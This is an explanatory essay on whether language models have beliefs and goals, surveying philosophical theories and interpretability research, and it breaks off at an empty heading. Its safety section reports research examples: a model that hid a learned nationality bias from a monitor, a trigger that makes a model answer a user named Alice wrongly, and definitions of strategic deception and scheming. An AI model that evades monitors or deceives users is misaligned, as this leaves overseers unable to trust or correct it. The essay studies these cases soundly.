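# Attributing beliefs and goals to language models: what the attributions mean and how they are tested

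## Beliefs, goals and language models: the basic notions

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further for conversation. People who use or study these models describe them as they would describe a person, saying that a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, wants to be helpful, or is trying to fix a bug. Philosophers call beliefs, wants and intentions *attitudes*, and they disagree about whether language models have any. The question matters in practice to AI researchers because two of the failures they worry about most, lying and deception, depend on what a system believes and intends.

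In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day early and told it that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ran only through 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he uploaded news articles, images and search results, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's web search tool off. After he turned it on, the model ran searches and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." Karpathy's own account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, adds that he may have had an early version with a stale system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

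This case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what the output says. Any reader of English can see that it says the year was not 2025 and the articles were fake. An attitude that an output expresses is a *stated attitude*, whether or not the model has it. The second question is whether Gemini 3 held that belief. The third is how anyone could tell, when most of the evidence is more output. The reply "My internal clock was wrong" does not settle whether Gemini 3 held the belief, because it is another stated attitude, this time about an earlier one. The replies also claimed "a massive case of temporal shock". BusinessGhana's article denies that the model felt any shock but states without qualification that it "believed the year was still 2024". Perhaps that is right, and belief requires less than shock does. But the model produced both claims by the same process in the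 same conversation, so the reason for accepting one and rejecting the other has to come from a view about what belief is.

Stated attitudes can also conflict within a single response. Gemini 3 generates reasoning text before its answer, and Google shows users a lightly summarized version. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked the model to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. The reasoning text described her newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario", but the answer supplied the edits with no hint of this. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports a February 2026 exchange about who leads the Department of War. The answer correctly named Pete Hegseth, but the reasoning text said the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire".

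The reasoning text is evidence, but the model generates it in the same way as it generates the answer, so it is not necessarily more sincere. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, cites findings that the content and logical validity of such text can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct.

### The attitudes

A *proposition* is what a declarative sentence expresses. It can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one, as "It is raining" and "Il pleut" do. The *content* of a belief, statement or goal is the proposition it is about, so "It's still 2024" and "2025 hasn't started yet", said on the same day in 2024, have nearly the same content. An *attitude* is a state directed at a content. Someone who hopes that the train is late and someone who fears that it is have different attitudes to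 the same content.

Chalmers (2025) sets out the main attitudes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and most of the examples here are his. To *believe* something is to take it to be true, as when a person believes that two and two make four. A *degree of belief*, or *credence*, is how likely one takes a proposition to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person whose degree of belief in rain today is 0.25 thinks the chance of rain is one in four. To *desire* something is to want it to be true, as when a cricket fan wants Australia to win the Ashes. An *intention* is directed at one's own action, as when a person intends to eat lunch soon. It differs from a desire to act, because people want to do many things that they never intend to do.

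Desire also has a numerical counterpart, *utility*. Unlike a degree of belief of 0.25, a utility of 0.25 arguably means nothing by itself, because desire has no obvious absolute scale and utilities may show only which of two outcomes a person prefers.

A *goal* is an outcome that a system is disposed to bring about even when circumstances change. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at that temperature, since it turns the heating on when an open window cools the room and off when sunlight warms it. Chalmers uses the thermostat to show how little a goal requires. It may have no attitudes in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the current temperature and aims at another. He notes that engineers already speak of an AI system's "models", "probabilities" and "goals" where a psychologist would speak of beliefs, credences and desires. The engineers' terms are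 less contentious, he says, because people do not usually take them to require a mind.

An interpreter has to identify both the content, which is the proposition a system represents, and the attitude, such as whether the system believes that proposition or has it as a goal. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside a network doesn't settle whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that has an earthquake as its goal is dangerous in a way that a system that merely believes one has happened is not.

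His list also includes *supposition*, which is taking something as given for the sake of reasoning. For example, someone might suppose that it is raining to work out whether a match would go ahead. In Blair's case, Gemini 3's reasoning text referred to working "within this imagined future". Taken at face value, this means that Gemini 3 supposed the year was 2025 but believed it was not. A model with both attitudes could still edit a newsletter well.

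Attitudes also differ in whether they are currently active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, which is a *standing* belief (Chalmers writes "dispositional"). When she wakes and judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is *active* ("occurrent").

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

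P(next token | all the tokens before it)

In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The network's *weights* are the numbers that determine this computation. Training adjusts them over trillions of words to improve the model's predictions. When the model runs, it turns each token into a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer using the other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the *activations*. Researchers can record them, alter them, or train a simple classifier called a *probe* to predict some property from them.

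*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes two loops that a chatbot adds to a model's predictions to produce a conversation. The inner loop draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the transcript and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates the replies with the user's messages.

Because the inner loop draws each token at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that when a model is asked whether it is 2025, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to "No" and 0.3 to "Yes" as the first token. In a hundred new conversations, about seventy answers will start with "No". Developers can also set a *temperature*, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.7 becomes roughly 0.84, so "No" appears more often even though the weights haven't changed. One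 answer is therefore only a small sample of what the model would say. The share of answers that start with "No" also depends partly on the temperature, which is set outside the network, so that share is a doubtful measure of how strongly the model believes anything.

Millière and Buckner call a model trained only to predict internet text a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. Given a question, it writes a plausible continuation, which may be more questions. Developers then train it further on example conversations, and after that on responses that people have ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The resulting model talks like an assistant with a consistent manner. It is a separate question whether a belief belongs to the trained model, to one conversation or to the assistant character.

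A model's *context window* is the text it can take in at one time, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so everything a chatbot picks up during a conversation reaches it through this window. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode standing attitudes and the activations active ones. If so, Karpathy's exchange looks less like a change of mind than its last lines suggest. Switching on search put new text into the window and so changed the activations, but any standing belief about the date would have remained after the apology. Consistent with this, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* found three months later that the model still seemed to start from 2024 and to need search results to bring it up to date.

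Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this machinery that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot believe anything. People who reason this way ignore the later training, which optimizes for more than prediction, and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Shanahan once wrote that a bare model "does not really know anything", but he rejects the common reading of this as the same argument. His objection is that the bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and he thinks the idea of belief is tied to behaviour.

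### Why the attributions matter

Safety researchers use definitions that refer to beliefs and goals. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A system *schemes* when it uses such deception to subvert safety evaluations and controls. They also discuss a definition on which a model *lies* when it states something it believes to be false. Without beliefs and intentions, these definitions could not distinguish deception or lying from a mistake.

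The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, borrow a scale from the study of animals to show how much this matters. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. One can test whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned habit is the better explanation.

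Language models raise the same problem. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been planning to conceal the bias, or it may only have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they want further experiments before anyone describes the behaviour as either.

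Lying can be hard to establish, even though it requires a belief and no plan, because a prompt can change what a model believes, if it believes anything. Suppose a model says the year is 2024 in one conversation and 2031 in another, where the system prompt gives the date as 2031. It has contradicted itself, but it may have been honest both times. Smith and colleagues argue that some apparent deception in existing tests is of this kind, and that in other cases the model may only be playing a deceptive character that the prompt set up. They take an example of the role-play problem from MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues proposed as a measure of honesty and that xAI uses in its risk management framework. To check whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

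Ordinary users have a stake as well. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Nathan Labenz, who used the model to make sense of his son's cancer diagnosis and treatment plan. He praised its readiness to tell him when he was wrong, though he kept checking its answers against another model. Someone in that position needs the model's stated confidence to indicate how likely it is to be right. The same review gives figures from AA-Omniscience, a test that scores correct answers against incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than its rivals, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. So when the model gave an answer on this test, it was right only about 56% of the time. If it had some internal estimate of its own reliability, its readiness to answer did not reveal it.

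### Two standards for an attribution

A researcher who writes that a model believes something may mean it literally, or may be using the attribution to predict what the model will do. These two uses require different evidence.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a description of a fact about the model. They find it plausible that models have degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have them, the published attributions could be generally false, because the techniques used may not track them. Millière and Buckner summarize the objections to these techniques: the confidence a model reports when asked is affected by randomness in its output, the number of times it repeats an answer depends on settings such as temperature,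 and using token probabilities requires some way to get from the probability of a word to confidence in a proposition.

Shanahan uses "literally" in a more modest sense. When he says that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for them where it would be for a person who said the same thing. His example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. Unlike a simple chatbot, a person can walk over, look, and change what they say. He accepts loose talk of what ChatGPT "thinks", which helps people make sense of its replies. In another paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he suggests treating a simple chatbot as role-playing something that has beliefs. Less caution is needed as a system gains ways to find things out. By this measure, "it believed" suits the second half of Karpathy's exchange better than the first, because the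 system could check the date and adjust its answers to what it found only when search was switched on.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defines the predictive standard as whether attributing beliefs to a model lets an observer successfully predict what it will do in new circumstances. This standard leaves open whether the model really has beliefs. According to one theory of belief, interpretationism, having beliefs just means that others can predict a system's behavior well enough by assuming it is rational, so meeting the predictive standard is nearly the same as really having beliefs. On other theories, an attribution can predict behavior well without being true. For example, "The thermostat wants the room warmer" predicts the heating very well, but few people would call it literally true.

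The predictive standard is harder to meet than it sounds because the predictions must hold in new circumstances. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. "It wants Alice to have false beliefs" and "the name Alice triggers wrong answers" both fit everything the model did in training. They predict different behavior if Alice announces that she will believe the opposite of whatever the model tells her. A model that wanted her to be wrong, and understood her, would start telling her the truth, while one that only responded to her name would keep giving wrong answers.

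## What it takes to have a belief, and whether language models qualify

When a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, whether it believes this depends partly on what belief is. Philosophers developed three main theories of belief for people and animals. One ties belief to what a system tends to do, another to the best explanation of its behavior, and the third to what goes on inside it.

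### Three theories of belief

*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to feel, in certain ways. A disposition can exist without ever showing, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), cite Ruth Barcan Marcus for the simplest version, on which an agent believes that P if it is disposed to behave as if P were true. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, because people who share a belief but want different things will act differently. On his definitions, an agent believes that P if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires, whatever they are, if P and its other beliefs were true. It desires that P if it tends to act in ways that would bring P about if its beliefs were true.

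To apply Marcus's condition to the chatbot, an observer has to check more than its answer to a direct question. The observer can test whether it writes "Canberra" when asked to address a letter to the Australian parliament, whether it corrects a quiz key that gives Sydney, and, if it can use a browser, whether it books flights to Canberra when someone asks for flights to the capital. A chatbot that passes all these tests behaves as if Canberra were the capital, and doesn't just have a verbal habit of producing the word when it sees "capital of Australia".

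Eric Schwitzgebel includes more than behavior among the dispositions that make up a belief. Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital is also disposed to draw certain conclusions and have certain experiences, such as surprise on reading that the capital is Sydney. There is no accepted test for whether a chatbot feels surprise. If experience is essential to belief, a chatbot could pass every behavioral test and we still wouldn't know whether it has beliefs.

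*Interpretationists* hold that a system has the attitudes that best explain and predict its behavior as rational. Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. One can use its physics, or its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour it was set for. One can also take what Dennett called the *intentional stance* and treat the system as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. People play against chess computers this way because nobody could work out the computer's moves from its wiring. For Dennett, anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many circumstances is a believer.

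Donald Davidson added that an interpreter has to find a subject's beliefs mostly consistent and mostly true, or the interpreter has no grounds for attributing any particular belief. David Lewis let the interpreter start from all the physical facts about a person and look for the attitudes that best satisfy the general principles connecting belief, desire and action.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald say that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (how many independently specifiable circumstances it covers) and its tractability (how easily one can derive predictions from it). "The apple fell because it wanted to" is tractable but has no power, since nothing independent of the fall shows when an apple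 wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" has more power, because it also predicts that she won't want more after four cups. Atomic physics would explain her behavior more accurately, but it isn't tractable, since nobody could use it to predict that she will buy coffee.

On this theory, the chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital if attributing that belief to it is part of a set of attributions that predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. The evidence would be its answers to questions nobody has tried yet, such as where foreign embassies in Australia are likely to be. The attributions don't have to predict everything it does. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people shiver, misspeak and invent memories, and that their beliefs and desires explain none of this. But if a model gave radically inconsistent answers on every subject, interpretationists would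 conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

*Representationalists*, of whom Jerry Fodor is the best known, hold that a system believes that P if it has an internal state that represents P and plays the causal role of belief. Perception and reasoning produce such a state, and it combines with desires to produce action. On this view, the answer "Canberra" is only evidence of a belief. To settle the question, researchers would have to find activations that represent Canberra as Australia's capital, alter them, and see whether the rest of the chatbot's behavior changes to match. If the answer switches to "Sydney" but the chatbot still addresses the letter to parliament to Canberra, they have found an association between words, or at most part of the belief.

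The theories can lead to different conclusions about whether something has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that aliens who behaved much as people do would have beliefs even if their insides were entirely different. Interpretationists can accept this immediately, while representationalists would first want to know whether anything inside the aliens plays the role that beliefs play in people.

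### Representations and dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory explains belief in terms of internal representations, dispositions to act, or both. They ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature and argue that models meet all of them.

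To count as beliefs, a model's internal states must carry information about the world. The main evidence that they do comes from Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

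The states must also cause the system's behavior. A probe might compute the board from a record of the moves even if the model doesn't represent the board. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that a square counted as a different color. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Fodor also required that representations interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT played just as well in the quarter of possible games that researchers had left out of its training. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as a mop. Like human subjects, it gave more weight to the object's physical structure and how someone used it than to why someone had made it.

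On another theory, the structure of a representation has to mirror what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. GPT-3 could label southerly and westerly positions in grids made of text after seeing examples of only northerly and easterly ones, even when the experimenters rotated the whole scheme.

The last condition is that some selective process, such as evolution, gave the states their function. Training keeps the settings that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think it matters that training adjustments, unlike mutations, are not random.

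This evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. Editing the activations does test causation. But Othello has few rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a model of its board may not amount to a model of the physical world. They also cite findings that Othello-GPT relies partly on thousands of narrow rules of thumb, and that models trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A". A result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-scale commercial model, bears more directly on belief. Researchers who traced its computations found the same core features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery for producing the final words. So at least some of the model's internal states track a sentence's meaning more closely than its wording.

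Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure whether language models have dispositions to act. They argue that a model can act sufficiently through text, since a person who spent their whole life typing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 made more generous proposals after it had played the responder. This is weak evidence of planning, because the model may have learned what responders face, or its output may have shifted with whatever text came before.

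Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, are better evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. An interpretationist can readily describe them as having beliefs about the code and wanting to satisfy the user. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts without memory of the last, and, according to Raphaël Millière, the training that makes models behave well produces only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The first is not very strong by itself, because an employee's goals at work also come largely from someone else. Millière's point is more serious, because competing tendencies would be hard to describe as one agent's desires.

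Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and goals to language models. If a slight rewording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal by various means. One possible reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own attitudes. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied outputs, which would make some of them lies. Instability is a problem for representationalists too, because it is doubtful that an internal state is a belief if it does not reliably guide behavior across prompts. But Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist's question will be easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. They conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions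 that belief also requires.

### Two arguments that models have attitudes

Lederman and Mahowald start from a view they call *bibliotechnism*, which holds that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or other attitudes of their own. When a photocopier prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because it did in the original. They argue that even a model's new sentences can inherit meaning this way, since the model takes its words from human text and has learned from that text to combine them intelligibly.

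Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to make up a new name for a historical figure of its choice and state some facts about that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved with the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But no one had used it for him before, so it cannot have inherited this reference from the training data. On a standard theory of names, due to Saul Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If that is right and "Marion Starlight" does refer to Robespierre, then the model had such an intention.

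The intention could have come from somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *The people who rated the model's answers in training.* But models without this training also produce apparently meaningful text.
- *The developers*, who may have intended the outputs to refer. But then the same model would write meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot and mere strings if another built it to measure the probability of sentences.
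- *The user who wrote the prompt.* But a program that generated prompts at random might hit on the same one, and the name would still seem to refer.
- *The reader.* They find this reply the most promising. The difficulty is that wind could blow sand into the shape of a sentence that readers understand, and most people would deny that the sand meant anything.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that invented names are some evidence for attitudes. That seems right, because the argument depends heavily on the intuition that the name refers. Readers can identify Robespierre from the description alone, and a skeptic can say that nothing more happened. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this answer, although it means treating apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

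Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that whatever has intentions has goals. Anyone who accepts the observation and these premises has to accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

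Cappelen and Dever do not derive these links from any one theory of mind. We recognize each other's beliefs without inspecting neurons or settling what belief is, and they see no reason to proceed differently with ChatGPT. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the reply that a language model is "just autocomplete", pointing out that a van Gogh is not just pigment suspended in oil.

The argument is weakest where it moves from correct answers to knowledge. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) notes that people learn from dictionaries, and from animal tracks in snow, without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that language models, unlike snow, answer questions and correct themselves when someone objects. But a skeptic will describe those abilities too as the production of suitable text, and will deny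 that anyone has observed understanding. So the argument has much more force for people who already speak of ChatGPT as answering them than for people who regard this as a figure of speech.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against inferring from a model's mistakes that it has no mind, since children say bizarre things and nobody doubts that they think. This warning is sound for occasional failures. But an interpretationist could not extend it to every failure, because an attribution compatible with any behavior predicts nothing, like attributing to an apple a desire to fall.

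### Skeptical arguments and replies

The best-known warning against this way of talking is in Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Such models imitate human language so well, he argues, that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see them as more human than they are. His reasons for withholding the words, including those he gave later, come to this:

1. A system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can check what it says against the world and adjust its behavior to what it finds.
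2. A language model that only exchanges text with a user cannot do this.
3. So such a model does not have beliefs in the full sense.

Shanahan has since made clear that the conclusion weakens as systems gain ways to find things out. Many chatbots can now search the web, read images and run code. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against the objection that models have no sensory contact with the things they write about, noting that engineers have already connected language models to cameras and to a robot arm that can find a bag of chips on a counter and pick it up. They also question whether such contact is necessary, since a capable reader of text could hypothesize about what produced the text, as scientists hypothesize about things too small to see.

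Goldstein and Levinstein discuss another argument about responsiveness to evidence, which they build on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton:

1. A state is a belief only if its owner ought to revise it in the face of strong contrary evidence.
2. Nobody ought to do what they cannot do.
3. After training, a model's weights are fixed, so it cannot revise anything.
4. So a trained model has no beliefs.

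They reply that a model does adapt to evidence within a conversation, but grant that the argument may still rule out standing beliefs stored in the weights. If it does, Gemini 3 could not have had a standing belief that the year was 2024.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, approach the matter through language:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
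2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim that what a speaker says depends on her intentions with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, so what she meant by "bat" must have fixed what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalize this by arguing that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one is in use. The intentions may be implicit, as they are in a child who speaks well but has never thought about meaning.

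Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions. They point out that a model receives the word "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the text is about caves or baseball, and that its training concerns only which tokens follow which. If it has any implicit beliefs, they say, these are about tokens. Readers find the outputs meaningful because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, much as they might read a sentence into an ant's trail. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz meaning* and accept that people can gain knowledge by relying on it.

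The claim about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the model, since later layers revise it and can make it different in the two texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, but so does any pattern of firing neurons. They credit Sita with separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, so they would have to explain what gives her brain states those contents and why the same explanation doesn't apply to a model.

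Others reply that speakers can borrow meaning from their community. A student who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, and perhaps a model refers to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing also requires an intention to use the word as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using the name to refer to the emperor, because they lack that intention.

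Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is limited as an argument about belief because it assumes that models lack the relevant attitudes and does not derive this from the lack of meaning. Lederman and Mahowald agree that naming something normally takes an intention, but they start from the apparent meaning of "Marion Starlight" and infer an intention behind it. The two pairs disagree about whether it is more certain that the name refers or that the model intends nothing. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, researchers who check whether two answers have the same content are comparing contents that readers supplied.

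Hofweber and colleagues present an argument that would work even if models did represent the world:

1. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false.
2. Training on text alone gives a model's internal states only one standard to meet, which is to help predict the next token.
3. So no internal state of a model trained only on text is a belief.

A person who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but a person who only imagines it has not. A model's internal picture of the world is like the imagining, because it can be false without being a mistake. Its purpose is to predict the training text, and a false but simpler picture would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better.

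Their own reply is that developers rarely stop at this stage. When human raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of what the model's states are for, and those states can become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. They admit that raters reward what they believe is true, which may not be close enough to rewarding truth itself. Raters also reward helpfulness and brevity, and nobody has said how much of the reward must depend on truth before a state counts as a belief.

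Hofweber and colleagues raise a parallel doubt about *coherence*, the requirement that beliefs fit together. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs are a fault in them. A language model learns from internet text, which is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduced them would be doing what it was trained to do. The answer is again that training for truthfulness changes the standard. The group calls something *irrational* if it falls short of a standard, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and *arational* if no standard applies to it, as with a toaster. Contradictory answers from a model trained only on text would therefore not be irrational, but the same answers from a chatbot trained to be truthful could be.

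Coherence also applies to degrees of belief, and for this Hofweber and colleagues need a way to get from token probabilities to credences. They ask the model, "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to yes (assent) and every reply that amounts to no (dissent). Evasive replies do not count. The model's credence in p is then:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

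Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to assenting to "Canberra is the capital of Australia", 0.08 to dissenting and 0.20 to evading. Its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. To be coherent, it would need a credence of 0.1 that Canberra is not the capital, which a researcher can check by asking. The method measures only what a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say it will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

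### Setting the question aside

Many researchers want to study what models do without first settling what belief is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, supplies vocabulary for this by describing chatbots as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret it, from its behavior, as believing that p. Interpretationists use this condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers does not claim that a system that meets it really believes p. A chatbot that names Canberra as Australia's capital and acts accordingly has that quasi-belief, whichever theory of belief is correct.

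Schwitzgebel offers the term "belief*" to people who suspect that belief requires consciousness. To believe* something is to have the dispositions to act and reason that go with believing it, and this does not require experience. So a chatbot could believe* that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if it has never felt anything.

In the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that terms like "quasi-belief" only postpone the question of whether a model has real beliefs, which he thinks philosophers will eventually have to answer. One could say that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions, quasi-desired to know more about the people it talked to. But to Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like one of degree.

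Lederman and Mahowald argue that treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behavior, including its mistakes, better than attributing attitudes to it does. Anyone who thinks a system has quasi-desires only if attributing them explains its behavior well can therefore deny that ELIZA has any, so the example is less damaging than it looks. Congdon is right, though, that we cannot postpone some questions forever. On one view in ethics, what can harm a being depends partly on its desires. Knowing that a chatbot has a quasi-desire is enough to predict what it will do next, but not to tell whether frustrating the quasi-desire would harm anyone.

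### When several interpretations fit

Quasi-belief and interpretationism both assume that an interpreter can find a best reading of a system's behavior. W. V. Quine argued that several readings may fit the behavior equally well. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Either translation will fit everything the speakers say if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words, such as the word for "same".

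Davidson saw that the problem extends to belief. Whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means to them and what they believe, but an interpreter observes only whether they accept it. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia." It may believe this. It may believe the capital is Canberra but want to please a user who seems to prefer Sydney. Or it may use "capital" to mean "largest city".

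More evidence would help. If the chatbot also names New York as the capital of the United States, the suggestion about "capital" becomes more plausible. If it answers "Canberra" whenever the user gives no hint, it was probably trying to please the user. Quine and Davidson's problem concerns interpretations that would still conflict even if we had all the evidence.

The two replies to instability that Goldstein and Levinstein describe may be a case of this. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that rent control works and, in another session, tells a landlord that it doesn't. On one reading, there were two short-lived agents, both sincere. On the other, a single agent that wanted to please told at least one of them something it did not believe. A researcher might look for a lasting belief by asking again when there is nobody to please. But whatever the chatbot answers, a defender of the first reading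 can say that the new session created a third agent.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The comparison fails for the chatbot, because "it lied" can't be converted into "it was sincere" as Fahrenheit can be converted into Celsius. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might predict equally well and that no further fact would decide between them. Lewis rejected this. He wrote that a proof that two sets of attitudes fitted all the known constraints perfectly would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

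Representationalists would look for the missing constraint inside the system. If one internal state about rent control stayed the same in both sessions while the answers changed, and if it guided behavior when there was no one to please, the single-agent interpretation would be better. But internal states also need interpreting. Goldstein and Levinstein note that several sets of things in the world can share the same structure, so a representation's structure does not determine what it is about. Evidence from inside the network can rule out some interpretations but may still leave more than one.

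## Looking for beliefs inside the network

Representationalists look for beliefs in a model's activations, and other theorists have practical reasons to look there too. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the usual ways of getting honest beliefs out of people don't work on language models. An experimenter can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and learn from the choice which outcome the person thinks is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can record a model's activations, alter them precisely, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like, which they can't do with a person.

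### How a truth probe works

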